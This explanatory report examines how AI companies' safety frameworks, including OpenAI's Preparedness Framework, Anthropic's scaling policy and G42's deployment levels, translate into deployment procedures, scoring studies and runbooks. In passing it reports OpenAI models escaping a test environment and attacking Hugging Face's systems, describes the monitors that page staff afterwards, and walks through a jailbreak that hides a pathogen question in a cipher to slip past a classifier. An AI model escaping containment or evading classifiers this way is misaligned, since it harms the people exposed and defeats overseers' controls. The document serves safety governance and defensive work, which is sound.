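# Turning AI Safety Frameworks into Procedures for Deployment Teams

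## What safety frameworks are and what deployment teams need from them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies follow much the same plan. The company describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and holds the model back until the protection is good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

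A deployment team, meaning the people who test, release, run and monitor a model, needs answers to smaller and more pressing questions, such as which test to run on which build, who reads the result, and who may call off a launch the day before it is due. The frameworks cover only some of these questions, so somebody has to write documents that cover the rest.

### Where the frameworks came from

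The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) described it as a set of technical and organisational protocols against catastrophic risks from people misusing a model or from a model acting by itself against its makers' intentions. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that perhaps the policy's most notable promise was to pause scaling or delay a release whenever its models' abilities exceeded its capacity to follow the matching safety procedures.

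A week after Anthropic's announcement came the general proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under it, a developer states what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which going on would be too dangerous. METR asked for five components:

- limits (which observations would show that it is unsafe to continue)
- protections (which current measures are needed to contain the risk)
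- evaluation (how the developer will catch early warning signs)
- response (whether it is prepared to pause)
- accountability (how outsiders can tell whether it is keeping its word)

METR also wrote that these policies need clear procedures, so that tests happen reliably and responses come in time. It expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough on their own and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It also doubted whether anyone could yet build tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

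OpenAI followed with a framework in December 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California law now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. The frameworks keep changing. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists Anthropic's at version 3.1. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, when most of it still dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

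### The usual parts

*Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, divides a framework into risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance.

The company begins with a threat model, a plausible route from the AI model to a catastrophe, such as someone with modest training using the model to make a known pathogen. It uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability at which it will require stronger protection. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers models that give a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Its "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Evaluations then test whether a model has those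 abilities.

If a model has dangerous capabilities, safeguards have to lower the risk. A safeguard can be a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, a limit on who gets access, or a security control that protects the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Governance covers who reviews the evidence, who decides, and how the framework may change.

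The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies have mostly used capability as a proxy for risk, but risk also depends on who has access to the model and which protections work. A test score that crosses a capability threshold can therefore show that a model needs safeguards, but judging whether those safeguards are good enough requires separate evidence.

METR found that all twelve published policies included safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting a release. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

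### Who does the work of a release

Evaluation staff build the tests, run them and write up the results. Safeguards engineers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and build the classifiers around it. Security staff protect the weights and isolate the computers that run risky tests. Product managers set the launch date and choose the features, so they can change the risk without changing the model themselves. For example, letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) may undo a refusal that the evaluators relied on. After launch, on-call staff answer alerts and investigators look into suspicious accounts.

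Some of the work happens outside the company that develops the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers, which serve models or applications built on them to end users. Either kind of firm may hold logs, user accounts or network permissions that a developer's procedure depends on. The developer then needs a contract or a technical limit to apply the procedure at that firm.

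A company can also reassign work faster than it updates its framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026 and divided the work by subject among senior staff on existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different subjects. Someone with a worrying test result needs to know who is responsible for that subject more than whether the team still exists, but OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't name these people. Its text on building evaluations refers only to "our team".

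### From policy to runbook

Organisations that run dangerous or complicated systems usually write their rules at several levels of detail. A policy sets out the aim, the scope, who owns the decision, and how to change the rules. A standard turns the aim into checkable requirements, with a measure and a passing level. A procedure sets out the order of the work, what triggers it, who is responsible, what evidence they must produce, and what follows from each result. A runbook is the procedure for on-call staff during an alert or incident. It has to include the first action, a time limit, the people to wake, and what to do if nobody is sure.

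OpenAI's rules on monitoring show how a general policy leads to more specific requirements. The policy requires a model with High capability to have security controls that meet the company's High standard. An appendix to the framework sets out part of that standard: staff on call around the clock, continuous monitoring of security logs, and approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure. It also calls for a rapid response to incidents but sets no time limit.

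OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new arrangement for internal training and testing, introduced in August 2026 after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Automated detectors watch the model's activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

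That is close to a real runbook. It has a trigger, a time limit and a default: a team that is still unsure after half an hour must treat the alarm as real and stop. The procedure, as published, could still cause trouble because three teams share the duty and no one person is required to stop the work. OpenAI also doesn't state who may restart it.

### Naming who does what

A responsibility matrix is the usual tool for this problem. It is a table that lists each task along with who does the work, who answers for it, who gives advice beforehand, and who hears about it. Managers often call it a RACI chart, from "responsible, accountable, consulted, informed". The usual rule is that exactly one person answers for each task. People who are consulted have no veto, which matters a good deal for launch decisions.

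The matrix below is based on the roles in the OpenAI framework. The Safety Advisory Group is a panel of company leaders that reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. A Capabilities Report contains the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and a Safeguards Report contains evidence that the protections work.

| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
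| Test the model and write the Capabilities Report | Not named | Not named | Outside evaluators, if OpenAI wants deeper testing and it is feasible | Safety Advisory Group |
| Judge whether the model crosses a threshold | Safety Advisory Group | The group's chair | Independent experts, if the group asks | OpenAI leadership |
| Write the Safeguards Report | Not named | Not named | Outside testers, in some cases | Safety Advisory Group |
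| Decide whether to launch | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group | Board safety committee; the public, for major releases |
| Respond to security incidents | On-call staff | Not named | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's public framework defines roles most clearly for the people who receive reports and least clearly for those who write them. OpenAI may well fill these gaps in internal documents, and its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, has a chapter on allocating responsibility.

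### One sentence, read by an engineer

OpenAI promises in its framework not to deploy models that reach a High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". The intent is clear enough, but an engineer preparing a launch cannot act on it without knowing which test to run, on which version of the model, what score counts, who judges the result, what to do if it is borderline, who can stop the launch, and what reopens the decision.

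The OpenAI framework describes two kinds of tests for dangerous capabilities. Scalable evaluations are automated and run on every covered model before deployment. Deep dives are slower and can include expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. The biology tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the idea to the release. Safeguards need different tests, such as paying outsiders to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) or timing how long engineers take to patch a known one. OpenAI offers these tests as illustrations and warns against reading them as a definitive checklist, so engineers still need instructions on which tests to run.

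Evaluators are to test for dangerous abilities on a variant of the model that almost never refuses, rather than on the version customers will get. They are to use its most capable settings and the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would try to get that much out of the model. Smaller or fine-tuned versions of a model already judged to be below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability, so someone has to watch for one.

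For the score, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are levels of performance suggesting that a model may have crossed the line. The framework gives no figures for them, and crossing one is not decisive, because the advisory group also weighs how sound the tests were. Each safeguard is also to have its own passing level, but no number is published for it. "Sufficiently" is vaguer still. OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means in practice in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the safeguards sections contain nothing about the level of assurance, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". He is right about the level of assurance, since the document describes the kinds of evidence in some detail but never specifies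 how sure the judges must be.

OpenAI has since moved towards a stricter form of evidence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI aspires to make these documents safety cases, which are arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

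The advisory group judges the results, and its chair makes the group's final decision. If a result is unclear, the group can ask for a deep dive, but the framework has little on what staff may do with the model in the meantime. OpenAI had to work this out in August 2026 for a model called Astra, at the higher, Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with added protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) lists. "Cannot rule out" is a workable rule for borderline scores because doubt alone is enough to bring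 in the stricter controls, and an engineer would want that rule in writing before the next unclear result.

The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to stop the launch. The advisory group can recommend against launching, but leadership appoints the group's members and may decide without it. The board can reverse a decision. An engineer who thinks the evidence is bad can raise a concern under a company policy, but the framework does not let them hold the release while someone looks into it.

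Several things can reopen the decision. OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. A significant change, such as releasing the weights, calls for a new assessment if the old reports no longer apply. OpenAI may also loosen its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly admits doing so, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. None of these triggers comes with a count or a deadline, so it is unclear, for example, whether two jailbreaks in a week would be reasonable evidence or whether it would take twenty.

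A usable procedure for biology would have to fill the gaps. It might work as follows, though all the figures are invented. Once engineers freeze the release candidate, the biology evaluation lead has five working days to run the agreed tests on a version that does not refuse requests. Any score above 55 per cent counts as crossing the threshold. Outside testers then spend 200 hours attacking the safeguards. If they find a way to get a complete dangerous answer, the launch is blocked until engineers have fixed the problem and the testers have tried again. The head of safety approves or refuses the release in writing, and the release software blocks any build without that person's signature. If three jailbreaks are confirmed in a week, the model goes back to the testers. The signature would probably be the hardest part to agree on, because the present framework lets the chief executive launch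 against the advisory group's advice, and a lock in the release software would remove that power.

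## How specific the published frameworks are

OpenAI's framework is one of the more detailed ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored it at 33 per cent, the second-highest score among the twelve they assessed. The median was 18 per cent. Their study, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, is the closest reading of these documents so far.

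### The SaferAI study

The twelve companies are those that promised a framework at the Seoul summit and then published one. Stelling and colleagues marked each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which they took from an earlier proposal for bringing risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into AI. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight:

- risk identification (how the company finds dangers, including ones it has not thought of yet)
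- risk analysis and evaluation (how much risk it accepts, and which measurements would show that it has gone too far)
- risk treatment (safeguards, security, and checks that they keep working)
- risk governance (who decides, who may object, and who audits)

A company scored 0 on a criterion if it never mentioned the subject, 10 for a bare mention, 25 for limited information, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75 or more for substantial detail. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results. The team published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree.

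| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
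| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Highest score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The bottom row gives the score a company would get if it copied the best available answer to every criterion. That score is 54 per cent, three times the median, so much of the missing detail already exists in some other company's framework.

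The scores measure published documents rather than company conduct. A company with careful internal practice but a thin policy scores badly, while one that promises outside audits scores well even if it hires a weak auditor. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. The ranking also depends on what the assessors count. AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, but Meta comes out slightly ahead in this ranking because it made more explicit commitments on modelling threats. Two scores near the top of the table also need caution. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses, and Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

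No company scored above 10 per cent on looking for unknown kinds of danger before release, and most scored zero. All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. OpenAI, for example, puts figures on severe harm but never states what probability of it would be acceptable. The median score for measures against a model escaping its developers' control was 6 per cent, because the companies mostly describe research they hope to do.

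Some of the narrower criteria matter more to a deployment team, and they show that the frameworks describe the launch decision fairly well but cover the work before and after it in much less detail. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Only three scored above 25 per cent for naming who owns each risk, with Microsoft highest at 75. Seven had little or nothing on how often to repeat the tests. Anthropic earned full marks there for tying tests to both fixed intervals and growth in computing power, and Naver promised them every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. NVIDIA scored highest on what happens after an incident, with a commitment to regular safety drills, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored zero.

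The frameworks describe security in more detail than protection against misuse. Amazon had the best score for security measures, 74 per cent, for nearly three pages that specify the encryption standard and the certification of the hardware holding the keys. The best score for deployment measures, which guard against misuse of a released model, was 40 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security staff could use established methods, whereas people who build safeguards for AI models have few to use. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable thresholds that these safeguards must meet, such as fewer than 1 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeding.

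### One company's deployment measures

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, ties four levels of deployment measures to the abilities of its models. The study quotes the levels at length. The last column of the table below lists the questions an engineer would still have to ask.

| Level | Aim | Measures | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | Model cards, channels for reporting harmful behaviour, security training, all of which "may be applied" | Which of these are compulsory, and who reads the reports |
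| 2 | Stop attackers from reliably getting weapons advice or automating powerful cyberattacks | Classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time, later review of all stored interactions, regular robustness tests, phased release starting with trusted users | How many dangerous requests the classifiers may miss, how soon the review happens, who counts as trusted |
| 3 | Resist sophisticated attempts at misuse | Real-time anomaly detection, encrypted data handling, simulated attacks with subject experts, phased release | Which test result blocks the release, and how long each phase lasts |
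| 4 | Resist concerted attempts that have the support of a state | "To be defined" | All of it |

Level 2 is concrete enough to plan and budget for. A team would know that it needs a fast filter, a slower review behind it, and a staged release, but not when any of the three was good enough. G42 promises to define Level 4 once its models need Level 3 measures, so it has at least said when it will do this. Stelling and colleagues, discussing the matching security level, object that G42 gives no plan for finishing the definition before a model needs it.

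G42 also has a stop rule. It must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the deployment level the model needs, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the security level. This rule is firmer than most, though "restricted" could mean anything from a waiting list to a cancelled launch.

The study scored G42 at 50 per cent for defining its deployment measures, the joint highest score, and at zero for showing that they would be sufficient. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also scored 50 per cent for definition, for similar reasons. Anthropic described its measures in detail for less dangerous models but stated only intended outcomes for more dangerous ones. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards", and Google DeepMind listed measures that its response "may include". In all four frameworks, the measures for more dangerous models are either not detailed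 or not binding.

### Why the detail stops

One explanation is that the frameworks were written for outsiders. The companies promised them to governments at an international summit, and legislators in California and the EU have since built duties around them. A document for outsiders can reasonably leave out the on-call rota, but it should be precise about what the company promises. Stelling and colleagues found that the current frameworks are not, and concluded that they suit a company's own learning better than outside accountability because the wording gives outsiders so little to verify. A regulator and an engineer would both struggle with a phrase such as "as appropriate". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) suggests that such phrases survive because the companies design the commitments, define the risks and choose the evaluation criteria themselves. When Anthropic revised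 its policy in May 2025, in ways that some observers called a weakening, no outside body had the power to demand a justification.

The difficulty of measuring risk is a better excuse for vague frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's report on risk taxonomy and thresholds compares AI with nuclear engineering, where risk estimates often rest on records of how frequently components have failed. AI developers have no such records for catastrophes that have never happened, so they rely on expert judgment. They also face attackers who adapt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, partly because developers change and release models too quickly for realistic tests.

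Yet Bengio and colleagues also chart developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker crafts inputs to get around a model's safeguards. Given ten attempts, sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time. Companies can evidently measure some failure rates, even if test results are limited evidence of how next year's attackers will do. But they have not published the failure rate at which they would hold back a release. Some capability thresholds are numerical too. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind used to give doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the third version of its framework refers only to "historical rates". The difficulty of measurement explains why a failure-rate limit would be uncertain better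 than it explains why companies haven't published one.

Secrecy explains some of the other missing detail. An attacker who knew the exact score at which a classifier blocks a request could adjust requests to stay just below it. In its report on mitigations, the Frontier Model Forum warns companies not to create "roadmaps for malicious actors" when they share information about threats. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that some companies reserve the right to redact what they disclose, for security or to protect intellectual property. But Amazon published its encryption standards and got the best security score in the SaferAI study. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold classifier settings and test questions, but a poor reason to leave out roles and deadlines, because the name of the person who can stop a release or the number of days between tests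 is of little use to someone trying to make a weapon.

Legal liability also gives companies a reason to be vague. Under California's law, a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. "We will test every month" is easier to break than "we may test". Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can create liability, but argue that frameworks are meant to provide this accountability.

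The evidence that companies have acted on this motive is circumstantial. Between its draft of February 2025 and its final version of August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places, dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with "we may notify". A month later, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Both revisions came out after the EU published its code of practice for such frameworks in July 2025. The timing is consistent with legal caution, but also with commercial pressure or second thoughts about an early draft.

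Finally, teams and tools change faster than policies. Some companies monitor a model with probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that engineers generally have to retrain them for each new version. A framework that specified a probe's settings would be out of date by the next release. Companies can also change their practices before they update their policies. OpenAI introduced new monitoring before it had finished rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of that monitoring at about 20 per cent.

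Policies can also change quickly. Anthropic brought versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 of its policy into force between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and published a marked-up comparison with each. When revisions are frequent, outsiders have to work out whether a sentence was removed because it was obsolete or because it was inconvenient. *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes in these documents, includes Anthropic's removal of a commitment on deleting model weights. The company had announced that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments as a class, but it had not mentioned that one.

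The usual way to handle fast change is to keep the policy stable and put the detail in documents below it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, partly does this by arranging safeguards by stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse once the public has access. Fast change is a sound reason to keep procedures out of a framework, but outsiders then have no way of telling whether the procedures exist.

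### Missing commitments or deliberate flexibility

Critics regard these gaps as failures of commitment. The harshest criticism comes from *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. The paper presents their own views, not those of the whole institute. They reviewed five frameworks, none later than March 2025, and the companies have since replaced some of the text they criticized.

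Collman and colleagues mainly argue that companies treat a test result as an upper limit on what a model can do, when it is only a lower limit. Evaluators report the abilities they managed to draw out of a model, and a user with better tools or the chance to train it further may later draw out more. To make the point, Collman and colleagues quote sentences from the frameworks and add the missing qualifications in braces, so that Google DeepMind's safeguards apply to models "{assessed as} reaching" a threshold. If the test misses a dangerous ability, nothing triggers the safeguards. They also criticize OpenAI's 2023 framework for allowing staff to investigate and overrule a false alarm but giving them no way to notice a dangerous ability that the tests had missed.

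Collman and colleagues also looked for the point at which a company would stop development. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to keep developing models it still rated high risk after safeguards. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but later removed the promise. Google DeepMind plans to monitor a model's written reasoning automatically. Collman and colleagues ask what staff would do about a warning and how quickly, which a runbook has to specify.

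Their remedy is for each company to publish figures for the total risk it thinks it is creating, how often its tests and safeguards are likely to fail, and the residual risk it will accept. They would accept guesses at first, provided the company revises them. They point out that NASA often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, together with the level at which it would halt. They suspect that AI companies avoid publishing such figures because an honest estimate of the total risk would make them look reckless.

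An evaluator could not work out from a figure for total risk which test score should block a release, and stating a guess precisely does not make it evidence. But setting a passing level for a safeguard requires a decision about how much residual risk is acceptable. Without that decision, a limit of 1 per cent on successful jailbreaks is as arbitrary as a limit of 5 per cent.

Defenders of the current frameworks reply that more precision now would be false precision. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic writes that "we cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards it will need. Its recommendations for the industry therefore ask developers to make a strong case for safety, without specifying how. Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite behind this approach to more than two years' experience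 with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Companies also have no finished rulebook to adopt. Ziosi and colleagues compared five frameworks with international risk management standards and found the standards more systematic, particularly in giving top management ultimate responsibility and requiring enough resources for the work. But the standards are often abstract and were not written for frontier AI, and the main standards body reviews them only every five years.

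In SaferAI's scores for risk analysis, even the best answers combined reach only 39 per cent. In governance, they reach 75 per cent, against a median of 20. Stelling and colleagues suggest that parts of risk analysis may still need to be invented, while governance may lag because companies have not adopted practices that already exist. On that reading, Anthropic's defence is fair for tests and safeguards that nobody has developed yet, but much weaker for risk owners, test schedules and escalation, which some companies have already put in writing.

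Neither side can show that a more precise framework leads to safer releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations currently use, but calls their effectiveness uncertain. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies comply, and there are no standardised external audits.

### The Frontier Model Forum's implementation reports

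The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, has tried to supply some of the missing detail in a series called *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. In its report on thresholds, the Forum uses the term "acceptable deployment threshold" for the test that a model must pass with its safeguards in place once it has crossed a capability threshold. The report quotes several companies' versions of this test. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. An engineer cannot test whether safeguards meet any of these three standards as worded.

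The same report leaves open what a model's risk should be compared with. A company can use a fixed standard from some past date, which is clear but may put it at a disadvantage if rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Or it can count only the risk that its model adds to what is already available, which allows standards to slip a little with each release. Under the second method, a test result that blocks a launch in January could be acceptable in June because a competitor has released something similar.

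The report on mitigations comes closer to engineering. It explains, for instance, how to choose a method for detecting misuse:

- A general language model with a prompt asking whether a text is harmful is quick to set up, but slow and expensive across many requests.
- A classifier trained for the purpose takes longer to build, and can then stop a dangerous answer while the model is still producing it.
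- A probe costs least to run but may miss complicated cases.
- Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases best and cannot keep up with large volumes.

The Frontier Model Forum describes testing each safeguard separately and then all of them together, since parts that work alone can fail in combination. Many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have. Some have begun to estimate residual risk by combining data on the effort needed to defeat the safeguards with experts' estimates of how many people would try and how skilled they would be. They can then vary the assumptions to see which ones change the estimate most.

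A safeguards engineer could draft a decent test plan from the Frontier Model Forum's report, but the plan would have gaps because the report describes what developers "may" do and sets no passing levels. The report explains that a classifier tuned to catch more dangerous requests will also block more harmless ones, but it doesn't specify who decides on that tradeoff. It expressly excludes organisational security, risk governance and safety culture, where a deployment team would look to find out who has authority over whom.

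### The earlier debate about AI ethics

AI companies had already faced a version of this problem with ethical principles. By 2019 dozens of companies, governments and professional bodies had published lists of values such as fairness and transparency. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that these lists resembled the principles of medical ethics but lacked the institutions that make medical ethics work. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and a duty to put it first. They have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that can punish them. AI developers had none of these to the same degree, so they could agree that AI should be fair while disagreeing about nearly everything fairness required.

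In *From What to How* (2020), Jessica Morley and colleagues collected publicly available tools and methods for applying ethical principles and sorted them by principle and stage of development. Most of the tools fell into a few categories, such as explaining a model's output at the testing stage, and other principles and stages had far fewer. Many of the tools also came with little help on how to use them.

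Later research found organisational obstacles that better tools would not have removed. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The workers described decoupling, meaning gaps between a company's policies, practices and outcomes. They struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches. Ethical problems were hard to measure, and managers rewarded measurable results. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships the workers depended on, and raising a problem often put their careers at some risk.

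Safety frameworks improve on the older lists of principles because they link a finding about a model to an action. But the people who have to report the finding also have launch deadlines to meet, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study showing that AI companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

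## Anthropic: from scaling policy to working safeguards

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It also published a plan for the safeguards behind the policy and a list of times it had broken its own rules. Outsiders can use these documents to trace a requirement partway from the policy to the engineers who have to meet it, and to see what the company did when a requirement proved awkward.

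### AI Safety Levels

Until 2026 Anthropic organised the policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a name that echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories handling dangerous germs. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), each level is a set of technical and operational measures. Its deployment standard covers misuse of the model by customers or staff, and its security standard covers theft of the model's weights.

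Every model had to meet ASL-2, which required a published model card, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, a bounty for anyone who found a universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly any question), and security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 applied in full to a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic needed ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals.

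Testers first made a quick comparison of the new model with the last one they had fully tested. They had to do a full assessment if the new model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown at least fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. For the full assessment, they mapped the likely routes to harm and tested a version without safety training. They also estimated what a realistic attacker could get out of the model and forecast how far its scores might rise before the next round. Ideally, all this would take about a month.

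The results went into a Capability Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Testers therefore knew what would follow from a borderline score. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its Astra model in 2026.

### What the ASL-3 standard required

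Under the deployment standard, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Version 2.2 has seven criteria:

- threat modelling (map the ways an attacker could use the model to cause a catastrophe)
- defence in depth (build several layers, each meant to catch what the others miss)
- red-teaming (show by simulated attacks that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently)
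- rapid remediation (find and fix jailbreaks quickly)
- monitoring (decide in advance which evidence would show that the risk is still acceptable)
- trusted users (set rules for who may have a less restricted model, and which other controls then apply)
- third-party environments (document how the model meets the same criteria on a partner's computers)

The security standard covered threats from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It did not cover threats from states that single out Anthropic or from about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees in security or related work.

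Once the measures were in place, staff had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that the measures were sufficient. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to accept it. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on the policy. They also had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

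Version 2.2 also had stop rules. If a model needed ASL-3 protection before that protection was ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model from use or, for a security failure, delete the weights. It also had to pause training any equally capable model until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher measures rarely. It promised to write and rehearse procedures for pausing training and for responding to stolen weights and severe jailbreaks. The policy does not include these procedures, which would be the runbooks.

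### The plan of October 2024

Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 safeguards on 15 October 2024, seven months before it needed them. It described four layers of protection against misuse.

Access controls come first. Ordinary customers get the standard safeguards, while a partner with a good reason for fewer restrictions, such as safety testing, is vetted for its trustworthiness and the benefits of its work. Real-time classifiers then check each prompt, and each answer as the model writes it.

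The third layer runs afterwards, when speed matters less. A small, cheap model scans the conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Anthropic's example paired Claude 3 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fourth layer is the response to a jailbreak found through monitoring or the bug bounty. Engineers patch it, retrain the classifiers and test them against the new attack. If they cannot patch it at once, they change the model's prompt to reinforce its limits, and human reviewers take the unclear cases.

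Suppose a user hides a question about a pathogen in a cipher that wasn't in the real-time classifier's training data, and the question gets through. An hour later, the cheap model flags the conversation and the stronger model confirms the problem. Engineers add the cipher to the training data so that the classifier blocks the next user who tries it. But the first user already has an answer, so the speed of the last two layers affects how much harm a new jailbreak can do.

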